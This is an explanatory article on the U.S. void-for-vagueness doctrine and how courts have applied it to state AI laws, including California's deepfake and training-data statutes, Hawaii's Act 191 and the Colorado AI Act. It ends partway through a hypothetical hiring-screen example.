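# The void-for-vagueness doctrine in challenges to state AI laws

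## When is a law too vague to enforce?

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine in United States constitutional law, a court may refuse to enforce a law that does not make clear what it forbids or requires. The doctrine rests on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bar the federal government and the states, respectively, from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Most of the famous cases concern crime, but in recent years companies, satirists and policy institutes have used the doctrine to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. Courts have ruled on a few of those laws, and critics have made similar arguments about the Colorado AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

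People in these disputes use "vague" in different senses. A think tank that calls a bill vague may only mean that the legislature should not pass it, while a company that sues over the same words is claiming they are unconstitutional. Neither claim changes anyone's legal duties until a court agrees.

A law can be void for vagueness because of either of two defects. It may fail to give fair notice, so that an ordinary person, or an ordinary member of the regulated trade, cannot tell what it demands, which is unfair to people who would have obeyed if they had known how. Or it may invite arbitrary enforcement, because it sets no standard and leaves police, prosecutors and juries to decide for themselves who has broken it. They then in effect make the law in the legislature's place. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a U.S. Supreme Court deportation case, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for four justices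 that the doctrine follows from the separation of powers, which requires Congress, rather than officials or judges, to define what conduct the law punishes.

### Where the test comes from

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the doctrine in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality" of the work. A contractor who paid less faced a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail for each day of violation. The General Construction Company was building bridges, including one near the town of Cleveland, and paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner told the company that the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute.

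The labor commissioner's own survey found that wages around Cleveland ran from $3 to $4.05 a day, and the company paid its 25 men between $3.20 and $6.50. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, reasoned that the phrase "current rate" covered all of these wages, so an order to pay no less than "the" rate had no definite meaning. It could mean the lowest rate, the highest or an average, and nothing in the statute favoured one reading over the others. The word "locality" was also unclear. Oklahoma's supreme court had defined it with expressions such as "near the place" and "neighborhood", which didn't tell a contractor where the locality ended. Sutherland wrote that a law violates due process when people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and will disagree about how it applies.

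Sutherland found that courts had upheld earlier statutes when their words had a technical meaning known in the trade or a settled meaning in the common law (the body of rules that judges build up case by case), or when the text or the subject supplied some other standard. He also allowed that "locality" might be definite enough in a different setting, though not in a law with criminal penalties. Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed only with the outcome, on the narrower ground that the company was not underpaying by any measure available around Cleveland.

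Lawyers today more often quote the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, and must give explicit standards to the people who apply it. The ordinance in that case passed the test, although its wording looks hardly more exact than "locality" and it could reach protesters. Rockford, a city in Illinois, had forbidden anyone on grounds next to a school in session to wilfully make a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" the school's peace or good order. The Court read those words in their setting, as a ban on wilful interference, actual or imminent, with normal school activity. It held that this gave fair warning and did not invite discriminatory enforcement.

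### How strictly courts apply it

The Constitution requires some kinds of law to be clearer than others. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required a $150 licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, sued instead of applying for a licence or asking the village for an interpretive rule. A federal appeals court found the ordinance void for vagueness, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

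Marshall, who also wrote this opinion, listed factors that make the test more lenient or stricter. Economic regulation gets more leeway because its subject is often narrow and because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the law, and can often ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties get more leeway than criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. Scienter, a requirement that the violator acted with a stated state of mind such as knowledge or intent, can help a law survive, mainly because it reduces the risk of punishing someone who had no warning. A threat to constitutional rights makes the test stricter, and Marshall considered this perhaps the most important factor. Laws that interfere with free speech, for example, face a stricter test because people who are unsure what is forbidden will also avoid saying things that are lawful.

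Suppose a state forbids warehouses to keep "an excessive quantity of flammable goods near homes" and lets its attorney general seek a civil penalty of $5,000 a day. The rule governs a business, carries no jail term and has nothing to do with speech, so a court would start from the milder test. "Flammable goods" would probably be clear enough if the storage trade has a working definition. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court accepted even "roach clip", a holder for the end of a marijuana cigarette, because sellers of such things knew the term. "Excessive" and "near" are more open to challenge. In *Connally*, the Court asked how near "near the place" meant, and it counted the Oklahoma law's accumulating daily penalties against it. The rule also does not require scienter, so an operator who misjudges the distance in good faith would still owe the penalty. Even so, a court might well uphold the rule,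 at least against a warehouse that stacks petrol drums along the wall of an apartment block.

If the penalty were six months in jail instead of a fine, the rule would look much more like Oklahoma's wage law, and a court might strike it down because of the two vague words. If the state kept the fine but instead forbade warehouses to publish "excessively alarming statements" about flammable goods, the rule would restrict speech, and a court would want the law to make clear what "alarming" means.

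One law can fall under several of these headings at once, but *Hoffman Estates* gives no rule for weighing them together. Rice's law review article *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls them "blunt categorizations". The ordinance in The Flipside's case fell under more than one heading. It nominally imposed only civil fines, of $10 to $500 a day, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal". The Court thought a relatively strict test might be appropriate, but the ordinance passed even that test.

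### Civil laws can fail too

State AI laws mostly regulate businesses and carry civil penalties, so a state defending one will usually ask the court to apply the milder vagueness test. That test helps the state, but the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine outside criminal trials for a century.

The Lever Act of 1917, a federal price-control law, made it unlawful to wilfully make an "unjust or unreasonable" charge for necessaries. In *United States v. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too vague to support a criminal prosecution. *A. B. Small Co. v. American Sugar Refining Co.* (1925) was a civil case, in which a refiner sued a buyer for refusing to accept sugar it had ordered. The Court held that the Act's standard could not determine whether the contracts were valid, because its words were so indefinite that they amounted to "no rule or standard at all".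 The same decision required the refiner to make a "reasonably diligent effort" to get a good price when it resold the sugar, which suggests that the Act's flaw was not the word "reasonable" itself.

A vagueness challenge can also defeat a regulator's penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) concerned the federal ban on indecent broadcasts. Under the commission's 2001 guidance, a key question was whether a programme dwelt on sexual or excretory material or repeated it at length. Fox then aired two awards shows in which a guest swore briefly, and ABC aired about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. In 2004 the commission announced that even a fleeting expletive could be indecent, and it applied the new approach to these earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, roughly $1.24 million in all, but did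 not fine Fox. The Court ruled for the broadcasters because they had no notice, under the policy at the time, that such brief moments could break the law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a rule is vague when nobody can tell which fact must be proved, not merely when a fact is hard to prove.

The Court went furthest in *Dimaya*, where five justices held part of the definition of a "crime of violence" void for vagueness. The government had sought to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, under that definition because he had two burglary convictions. The clause covered any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force, so judges had to ignore what Dimaya had actually done, imagine the ordinary case of burglary, and decide whether it was risky enough. The government argued that a deportation law needs less clarity because deportation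 is a civil matter. Kagan and three other justices answered that deportation is so grave that the strictest version of the test applies.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, the fifth vote, thought that answer too narrow. He pointed out that civil penalties now include the loss of homes and professional licences, and even indefinite confinement, so they are often harsher than the penalties for minor crimes. He saw no good reason to require Congress to speak more clearly when it deports someone than when it strips a citizen of the licence that supports a family, and little reason for due process to demand less than fair notice in civil cases generally. This is a good argument, and it will appeal to companies facing large civil penalties, but no other justice joined it. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, said the Court did not need to decide which standard applied because he thought the clause was clear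 enough under either. The greater tolerance for civil and economic laws in *Hoffman Estates* therefore still stands.

A state can also cite an older case, *Nash v. United States* (1913). The defendants, who faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law, objected that juries will differ over how much restraint of trade is too much. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the objection, writing that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his estimating some matter of degree as a jury will later estimate it. A civil fine can surely depend on such a judgement if a prison sentence can.

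*Connally* offers a way to reconcile *Nash* with the sugar case. The Court explained *Nash* as a case about words with a settled common-law meaning, which provided a standard even though people might disagree at the margin. Similarly, Gorsuch objected in *Dimaya* that the deportation clause drew on neither an existing body of law nor common experience. On this reading, a term of degree is tolerable when judges have decided cases to reason from, as they did for the refiner's duty of reasonable diligence but not for an "unreasonable" price. The line is not sharp, and a legislature that borrows an old legal phrase for a new subject can expect an argument about how much of the old meaning still applies.

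### Facial and as-applied challenges

A facial challenge claims that a law is invalid as written, no matter whom the state applies it to, while an as-applied challenge claims only that the law is invalid as applied to the person suing. The broadcasters won on as-applied grounds. According to SCOTUSblog, a site that reports on the Supreme Court, the Court held 8–0 that the commission's standards were vague as applied to these broadcasts. ABC's stations escaped their fines, but the Court did not strike down the indecency policy itself.

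Facial challenges are much harder to win. Under *Hoffman Estates*, if a law does not reach constitutionally protected conduct, the challenger must show that it is vague in all its applications. A court looks at the challenger's own conduct first, and someone whose conduct the law plainly covers cannot complain that it is unclear for others. The Flipside's challenge failed because it admitted selling roach clips and had displayed drug-related books next to its pipes. The appeals court had worried about how the law would apply to a paper clip sold beside a copy of *Rolling Stone*, but the Supreme Court left such questions until a prosecution raised them.

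A business that sues before enforcement begins has no record of how officials behave, so its claim of arbitrary enforcement is mostly prediction. In the village's case, the officials who wrote and policed the ordinance gave confused testimony about what it covered and said they would rely on police officers' judgement. Marshall admitted that arbitrary enforcement was a real risk but declined to void the ordinance over it. He said that when a court reviews a business regulation on its face, the main question is whether it gives fair warning.

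Two later decisions have adjusted these rules, in opposite directions. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on knowingly giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. They argued that the terms were vague, and because their teaching was speech, they had a claim to the stricter test. The Court held that the statute plainly covered most of what they proposed, and that people whose own conduct is plainly covered cannot win a vagueness claim by pointing to unclear cases involving others, even when the law restricts speech. Harm to other people's speech belongs to a separate First Amendment claim, overbreadth, which is that a law restricts too much protected expression.

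*Johnson v. United States* (2015) helped challengers. The Court struck down part of a federal law that imposed a 15-year minimum sentence on certain repeat offenders. The clause counted any earlier crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and, as in Dimaya's case, judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined ordinary version of the crime. The government argued that the clause was valid because some crimes obviously qualified. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that its precedents contradicted the idea that one clear application saves a vague provision. The Court had struck down the Lever Act's ban on unreasonable prices, for example, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would certainly have been unreasonable.

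The two decisions are in tension. *Johnson* makes it hard to insist that a law must be vague in every application to be struck down on its face. But the Court did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*, and *Johnson* involved long prison terms and a law that required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime. A company that challenges an ordinary civil regulation on its face should probably still expect a judge to first ask whether the law clearly covers the company's own conduct.

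### How a legislature or a court can cure vagueness

The simplest way to make a vague law clear is to set a numerical threshold. If the invented warehouse rule forbade more than 500 gallons of flammable liquid within 300 feet of a dwelling, an operator could check compliance with a gauge and a tape measure. The threshold will catch some safe warehouses and miss some dangerous ones, but that is an objection to the policy rather than to the rule's clarity. Marshall made the same distinction in *Hoffman Estates*. If the state's courts had read the village's ordinance to cover every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could have called it excessive but not vague.

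Definitions can also make a law less vague. In *Dimaya*, Gorsuch recalled an old English statute against stealing "sheep, or other cattle". "Cattle" then covered so many animals that the court gave the word no effect, and Parliament passed a new law that named bulls, cows and oxen. A definition helps only if it is clearer than the word it defines, and Oklahoma's definition of "locality" was not.

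A scienter requirement cures vagueness less completely than is often assumed. It protects people who had no idea they were doing anything wrong, but it does little for a seller who knows what he charged for sugar and cannot tell whether the price was unreasonable. It also doesn't help a prosecutor decide where to draw the line. The Court found the Lever Act's ban on unreasonable prices void even though the ban already included the word "willfully."

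A legislature can also leave the detail to an agency. Marshall wrote that in economic regulation administrative rules will often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard, and he counted the village's power to issue such rules in its favour even though it had so far issued only licensing guidelines. But an agency can later change the standard, and the broadcasters' case shows that it must give notice before it punishes anyone under the new version. The legislature can instead add a safe harbour, which protects from liability anyone who takes specified steps. The main duty remains as uncertain as before, but a cautious firm has at least one course that it knows to be lawful, provided that the steps are clear.

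The last cure for vagueness is a limiting construction, a narrower reading by a court or agency that removes the uncertainty. When a state law is challenged in federal court, *Hoffman Estates* requires the judge to consider any limiting construction that a state court or enforcement agency has offered. In *Connally*, the Court accepted Oklahoma's reading of "locality" but found that it did not remove the uncertainty. A federal judge's own narrower reading does not bind state courts, which have the final word on what the state's statutes mean. If they rejected it, a business that had relied on it would face the broader law. So unless the statute's words readily support the narrower meaning, a federal judge must rule on them as they stand or, where state procedure allows, ask the state's highest court to interpret them.

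Federal judges show similar restraint in speech cases. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a First Amendment challenge to a California law on election deepfakes, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California listed several narrower laws the state could adopt, such as one confined to false statements about when, where and how to vote. He permanently blocked the statute rather than reading any of those limits into it, and left the redrafting to the state.

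## Which AI laws have courts tested for vagueness, and what did they decide?

Federal trial judges have ruled on vagueness claims against at least three state AI laws. Two of the laws restricted election deepfakes, which are digitally made or altered recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. A judge in California held one void for vagueness, and a judge in Hawaii held the other void on the same ground. The third law requires AI developers to describe their training data, and another California judge refused to block it while the case continues.

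### California's election deepfake law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice-president and a presidential candidate. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls called the video a parody in its title, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. On 17 September he signed AB 2839, and Kohls sued the same day.

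AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly and "with malice" distributing "materially deceptive content" in an election communication. The term meant digitally created or altered content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The content also had to show a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said, and be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". Parallel provisions covered content about officials and voting equipment if it was "reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome" of an election. The ban began 120 days before an election, and anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label in type at least as large as any other text in the video.

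Judge John Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 with a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while a case proceeds and usually requires the challenger to show it will probably win. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) rests on the First Amendment. Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and found that California could protect its elections with counter-speech and existing laws such as defamation. Kohls had also claimed that the law was vague, but Mendez wrote that he did not need to decide that claim. He did criticize the harm provisions for lacking "any objective metric", but only in explaining how much protected speech they covered.

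Mendez ruled on the vagueness claim in August 2025. By then the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, had joined the case, and both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he again held that AB 2839 failed strict scrutiny, and separately held that it was void for vagueness under the Fourteenth Amendment.

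He reasoned that vagueness is a more serious problem when a law restricts speech. He found the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" too subjective because a video's effect depends on who watches it. His example was a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The video might please the candidate's base and alienate other voters, so a person posting it could not tell whether it would help or harm the campaign.

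Mendez's argument that the standards depended on value judgements is not quite enough on its own. Whether a video costs a candidate votes is a question of fact, although a very hard one, and the Supreme Court said in the *Fox* broadcasting case that a law is not vague merely because a fact is hard to prove. Mendez's stronger point was that AB 2839 set no threshold of harm. He cited a federal appeals court that had called a ban on practices "likely to harm" "pretty vague", partly for that reason. A speaker could not tell from the statute whether putting off a few voters was enough, or whether the video had to lower the candidate's total vote, and if so by how much. Oklahoma's "current rate" of wages had the same kind of gap.

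Mendez also relied on an exchange at oral argument. He asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody video that had started the dispute, and the lawyer took no position. Mendez accepted that every law has marginal cases, but he thought that if nobody could say whether the law covered this video, its scope was too indeterminate. Finally, he found that the law invited arbitrary enforcement, because any official or recipient of a video could decide for themselves what harms a candidate's prospects.

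The point about the Harris video seems to conflict with an earlier part of the same order, where Mendez rejected the state's argument that AB 2839 did not cover parody and found that the plaintiffs' unlabelled videos would violate it. If the law plainly covered those videos, the state could argue that *Humanitarian Law Project* rules out the plaintiffs' vagueness claim. The two passages can perhaps be reconciled, since the first is mostly about whether the videos looked authentic and the second is about the law's overall reach, but an appeals court would probably want an explanation.

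The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) had defended the law as clear. The state argued that people can easily tell whether they have digitally altered a recording and whether it shows a candidate saying something the candidate never said. It also argued that the words "knowingly" and "with malice" protected anyone who shared a fake by accident. The state took its definition of malice, knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth, from the rule for defamation of public figures. It compared the "reasonable person" test for deceptive content to the line that courts already draw in defamation cases between statements of fact and parody. It added that uncertainty at the margins does not justify striking down a law that is clear in most of its intended applications.

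These answers are reasonable for most of the statute, but the brief's vagueness section hardly addresses the element that Mendez found vague. It explains how a speaker would know that a video is altered and false, but on harm it says only that the content must be "likely to cause tangible harms". The scienter requirement had the same limit, since a person could know that a video was fake without knowing whether it would hurt the candidate.

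The August 2025 order protects only the named plaintiffs. Another satirist could cite it, but other trial judges would not have to follow it. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, California did not appeal the 2024 injunction. The state went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Hawaii, in September 2025, but the institute's account of the briefs describes a dispute over AB 2655, a companion law on how large online platforms handle deceptive election content. The vagueness holding on AB 2839 therefore does not seem to be under review. The challengers also argue that AB 2655 is vague, so the Ninth Circuit may still address vagueness in deepfake laws.

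### Why recklessness did not save Hawaii's law

Hawaii's Act 191 banned recklessly spreading materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or chances of election, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters". The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election. A first violation was a petty misdemeanour, and the people depicted, candidates, and organisations representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue.

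The Babylon Bee challenged Hawaii's Act 191 too, together with Dawn O'Brien, who lives in the state and has about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels". On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that the act failed strict scrutiny, restricted too much protected speech, and was void for vagueness (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

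Park found both defects that make a law void for vagueness. Speakers had no objective standard to follow, because they had to judge for themselves the risk that a post would sway voters or hurt a candidate. Enforcement agencies had to make the same judgment, and since the Act did not require actual harm, they could rely on their own biases. Park noted elsewhere in the order that nobody sues when a fake helps their side, so enforcement would probably fall on critics.

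Hawaii argued that the scienter requirement narrowed the law. Park answered in a footnote that it did the opposite and "unconstitutionally clouds" the central prohibition. Whether a recklessness requirement makes a law clearer depends on the risk. A driver who races past a school at closing time disregards a risk that everyone can identify. Act 191's requirement concerned the risk of changing how people vote, and almost everyone who posts about an election hopes to do that. O'Brien said as much in her declaration. The requirement could therefore do little to separate the guilty from the innocent. To apply it, a court would have to decide how large a risk of persuasion is too large, which the Act did not specify.

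A law is not vague merely because it asks people to assess a risk. Much of the criminal law does that, and the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Nash*. Park's holding is easier to defend on the narrower ground that *Connally* suggests. Judges have long experience deciding when driving is reckless, but there is no comparable body of decisions on how much a speaker may risk influencing an election with a fake image.

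The state also asked Park for a limiting construction. Act 191 defined "advertisement" as almost any communication supporting or opposing a candidate, and the state wanted her to read it as covering only plain appeals to vote for or against one. Park declined because the Ninth Circuit had decided in 2015 that Hawaii's definition was "sufficiently precise without a limiting construction", and she saw no reason to narrow words whose meaning was clear. She objected instead that the definition covered too much. She also criticised the phrase "digital technology", which the Act left undefined and which could cover even the slightest edit to a photograph.

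Her order bars the state's officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, not just the plaintiffs. It came three days before the ban was due to resume for the 2026 elections. It is unclear whether Hawaii appealed.

### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop those systems. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

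xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. (It has also sued Colorado over a different AI law.) According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, xAI argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused to grant a preliminary injunction on any of these grounds.

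The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes Bernal's reasoning on vagueness at length. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that the statute follows it with a precise list of what the summary must include. xAI also objected that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal observed that the company had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the word was ambiguous by industry standards.

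The list of topics is not exhaustive, so xAI argued that a developer cannot know what else it must disclose. Bernal replied that the Ninth Circuit does not treat criteria as vague merely because a law lists no factors. He reasoned that if a law with no list can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete list probably is too. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A law with no list may be clear because its main standard is clear, but Bernal had just relied on the list to make up for a weak main standard. A developer that covers all twelve topics could still face a complaint that it left out something not on the list.

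*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also notes that the statute does not say how detailed a summary must be, and that the state's attorney general had not yet issued guidance. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition statute. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures, and Sokhansanj described OpenAI's as particularly general. These disclosures show that developers can write a summary, but not that the summaries satisfy the law. If the attorney general accepted them as sufficient, other developers would have a model to follow.

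Bernal left two of xAI's other questions open. The statute refers to data used for "training" in one place and "development" in another, and he said he would need evidence of the legislature's intent and the industry's usage to decide whether the difference matters. xAI also asked whether it would have to make disclosures for systems licensed from other companies. Bernal held that xAI had to face this problem itself before he would decide it, because it had brought an as-applied challenge, and xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" regarding the AI industry.

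Bernal was predicting who would win and wrote that later evidence might require a different answer, so the ruling does not establish that AB 2013 is clear. xAI appealed the same month. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only the refusal of a preliminary injunction, so the court could affirm because the record is thin and leave the meaning of "high-level summary" for later.

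### Why the deepfake laws failed and the disclosure law did not

AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose facts about its own past conduct, such as whether it bought its data and when it started using them. Collecting those facts may take a lot of work, and the developer may be unsure how many to publish, but it knows where to look. The deepfake laws, by contrast, required speakers to predict how strangers would react to a video, which they could not do reliably even with care and good records.

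The subject of each law also mattered. Mendez and Park both applied the stricter test because the deepfake laws restricted political speech. Because AB 2013 gives customers information about a product, Bernal considered it a regulation of commercial speech, which receives less protection. His reasoning on vagueness considers what people in the trade understand, so it looks much more like the approach *Hoffman Estates* prescribes for business regulation.

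The cases were also at different stages. Mendez and Park gave final judgment on laws as written, after both sides had filed evidence. Bernal had only early filings from a company that had to show it would probably win. A similar company might do better with stronger evidence, for example that a regulator had rejected one summary and accepted another much like it.

These differences all favoured the same side, so three cases cannot show which was decisive. But the reliance on predicted effects probably mattered more than the political subject. The narrower ban that Mendez suggested, on false statements about how to vote, would still restrict political speech and might face a First Amendment challenge, but people could easily tell what it prohibited.

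### How much the vagueness holdings mattered

The challengers in both deepfake cases would have won without the vagueness claim. Judges Mendez and Park each reached it only after holding that the law failed strict scrutiny, and Mendez had blocked AB 2839 in 2024 without ruling on vagueness. An appeals court that agreed with their free speech rulings could affirm without addressing vagueness.

A Montana case had a similar result in September 2026. In the 60 days before an election, the state required a disclaimer on AI-generated political advertisements that depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or to otherwise deceive a voter. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters found the law likely to violate the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel,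 a former state lawmaker, and his political action committee. The reported ground is free speech, so the decision should not count as a ruling on vagueness.

The same weakness can count against a law under both the First Amendment and the vagueness doctrine. In Hawaii, Park objected under the First Amendment that Act 191 required only a speculative "risk" of harm, which took it beyond traditional limits on speech such as defamation and fraud. She then objected under the Fourteenth Amendment that nobody could measure that risk. But fixing one problem may not fix the other. A state can answer a vagueness objection by defining its terms, but a clear ban on political parody would still be unconstitutional. A legislature might satisfy strict scrutiny by letting only injured candidates sue and dropping the requirement for oversized labels. If it kept the words "reasonably likely to harm", it would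 still have to deal with Mendez's vagueness holding.

The deepfake rulings are of limited use to companies that want to challenge other kinds of AI law. Both judges stressed that political speech gets the strongest protection, and neither considered whether the same words would be too vague in a law about commercial products. Bernal's ruling is closer to such a case, but it is preliminary and concerns a duty to disclose facts rather than to prevent harm.

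## Were the Colorado AI Act's central terms too vague?

No court has decided this question. In April 2026 xAI asked a federal court in Colorado to strike down the act, and vagueness was one of its six claims. The state agreed within weeks not to enforce the act for the time being, and in May the legislature replaced it. The new law drops most of the language that xAI attacked but keeps some of it.

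### The definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It placed duties on developers, who make such systems, and on deployers, who use them. Most of those duties depended on a series of linked definitions.

The Act defined a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" as one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident received education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A "substantial factor" had to come from an AI system, help make the decision, and be capable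 of altering the outcome. The term also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about the resident that someone used "as a basis" for the decision.

"Algorithmic discrimination" meant any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people on the basis of an actual or perceived trait. The listed traits included race, sex, age and disability, along with less common ones such as limited proficiency in English. The definition excluded the use of a system for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

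Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This is the usual standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, and a violation carried a civil penalty of $20,000.

### Does "unlawful" supply a standard?

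xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes a constitutional claim, not just a complaint about policy. It argues under the Fourteenth Amendment that the act failed to give fair notice and invited arbitrary enforcement. xAI also wants the stricter test for laws that restrict speech, on the theory that a company speaks through its choices in training a chatbot. If a court rejected that theory, it would probably apply the looser test for economic rules.

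xAI starts with "algorithmic discrimination". It asks how differential "treatment" differs from differential "impact", and how either relates to the traditional legal tests. The word "unlawful" supplies much of the answer. Discrimination law already distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The natural reading is that the act covered both, but only where the law already forbade them. A firm could therefore consult decades of court decisions, and *Connally* suggests that an outside standard of this kind can make a statute definite enough.

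Other parts of the complaint help the state on this point. xAI argues that Colorado did not need a new law because federal civil rights statutes and their Colorado counterparts "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same subject matter". It also cites three lawsuits under older discrimination statutes, over software used in hiring, insurance claims and tenant screening, to show that people disagree about whether algorithms discriminate. But the cases also show that judges can apply the older statutes to AI.

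The reference to existing law has limits, though. Disparate-impact law works differently across the eight areas, and its future is uncertain. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. The list of traits is also hard to interpret. If "unlawful" means forbidden by some other law, then limited English proficiency counts only where another law protects it, and the act did not identify which laws to consult. If "unlawful" means something else, the act did not define it. The first reading is much better, but it would have required a developer with customers in all eight areas to study a long list of statutes. That work would be a burden and some of the answers would be disputed, but the difficulty of a legal question does not necessarily make the law vague.

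xAI's question about "perceived" traits is weaker. It asks whose perception counts and offers two candidates, the person who suffers the discrimination and the AI system. It leaves out the obvious one, the employer or lender who makes the decision. An employer who rejects an applicant after wrongly taking him for a Muslim has acted on a perceived religion. It is harder to say when a model "perceives" a trait, for example if it gives weight to a postcode that correlates with race, but that is a question about marginal cases.

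The act did not define "historical discrimination", a term in one of its exceptions. xAI asks how far back a company must look, and whether prejudice against Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century would count. The answer might rarely matter, because the exception also covered efforts to "increase diversity", although that term was undefined too. xAI overstates the exception when it says a developer could have escaped liability by building an AI whose sole purpose was to increase diversity, because the act protected only efforts to expand a pool. Software that finds more people to invite to apply might have qualified, but software that then ranks the applicants would not, because it does something other than expand the pool. A cautious firm can also decline to rely on an unclear exception, which makes the lack of notice less serious than in the main prohibition.

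### A hiring screen with unequal results

Suppose an employer in Denver uses an AI system to screen job applications. The system passes 60 of 100 applicants from one racial group and 42 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is 70 percent of the first group's.

Much of this case was clear under the act. The system was high-risk because it rejected job applicants, and employment was one of the act's eight areas. The employer was a deployer and the company that made the system was a developer, so both owed reasonable care. It did not matter whether either meant to disfavour the second group. Once they had seen these figures, neither could easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

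The act set no numerical threshold, so it left open whether a ratio of 0.70 was unlawful. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employee selection. Under it, agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The second group would have needed 48 passes to reach 80%. But the guideline is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not a definition of illegal discrimination, and Colorado's act did not adopt it.

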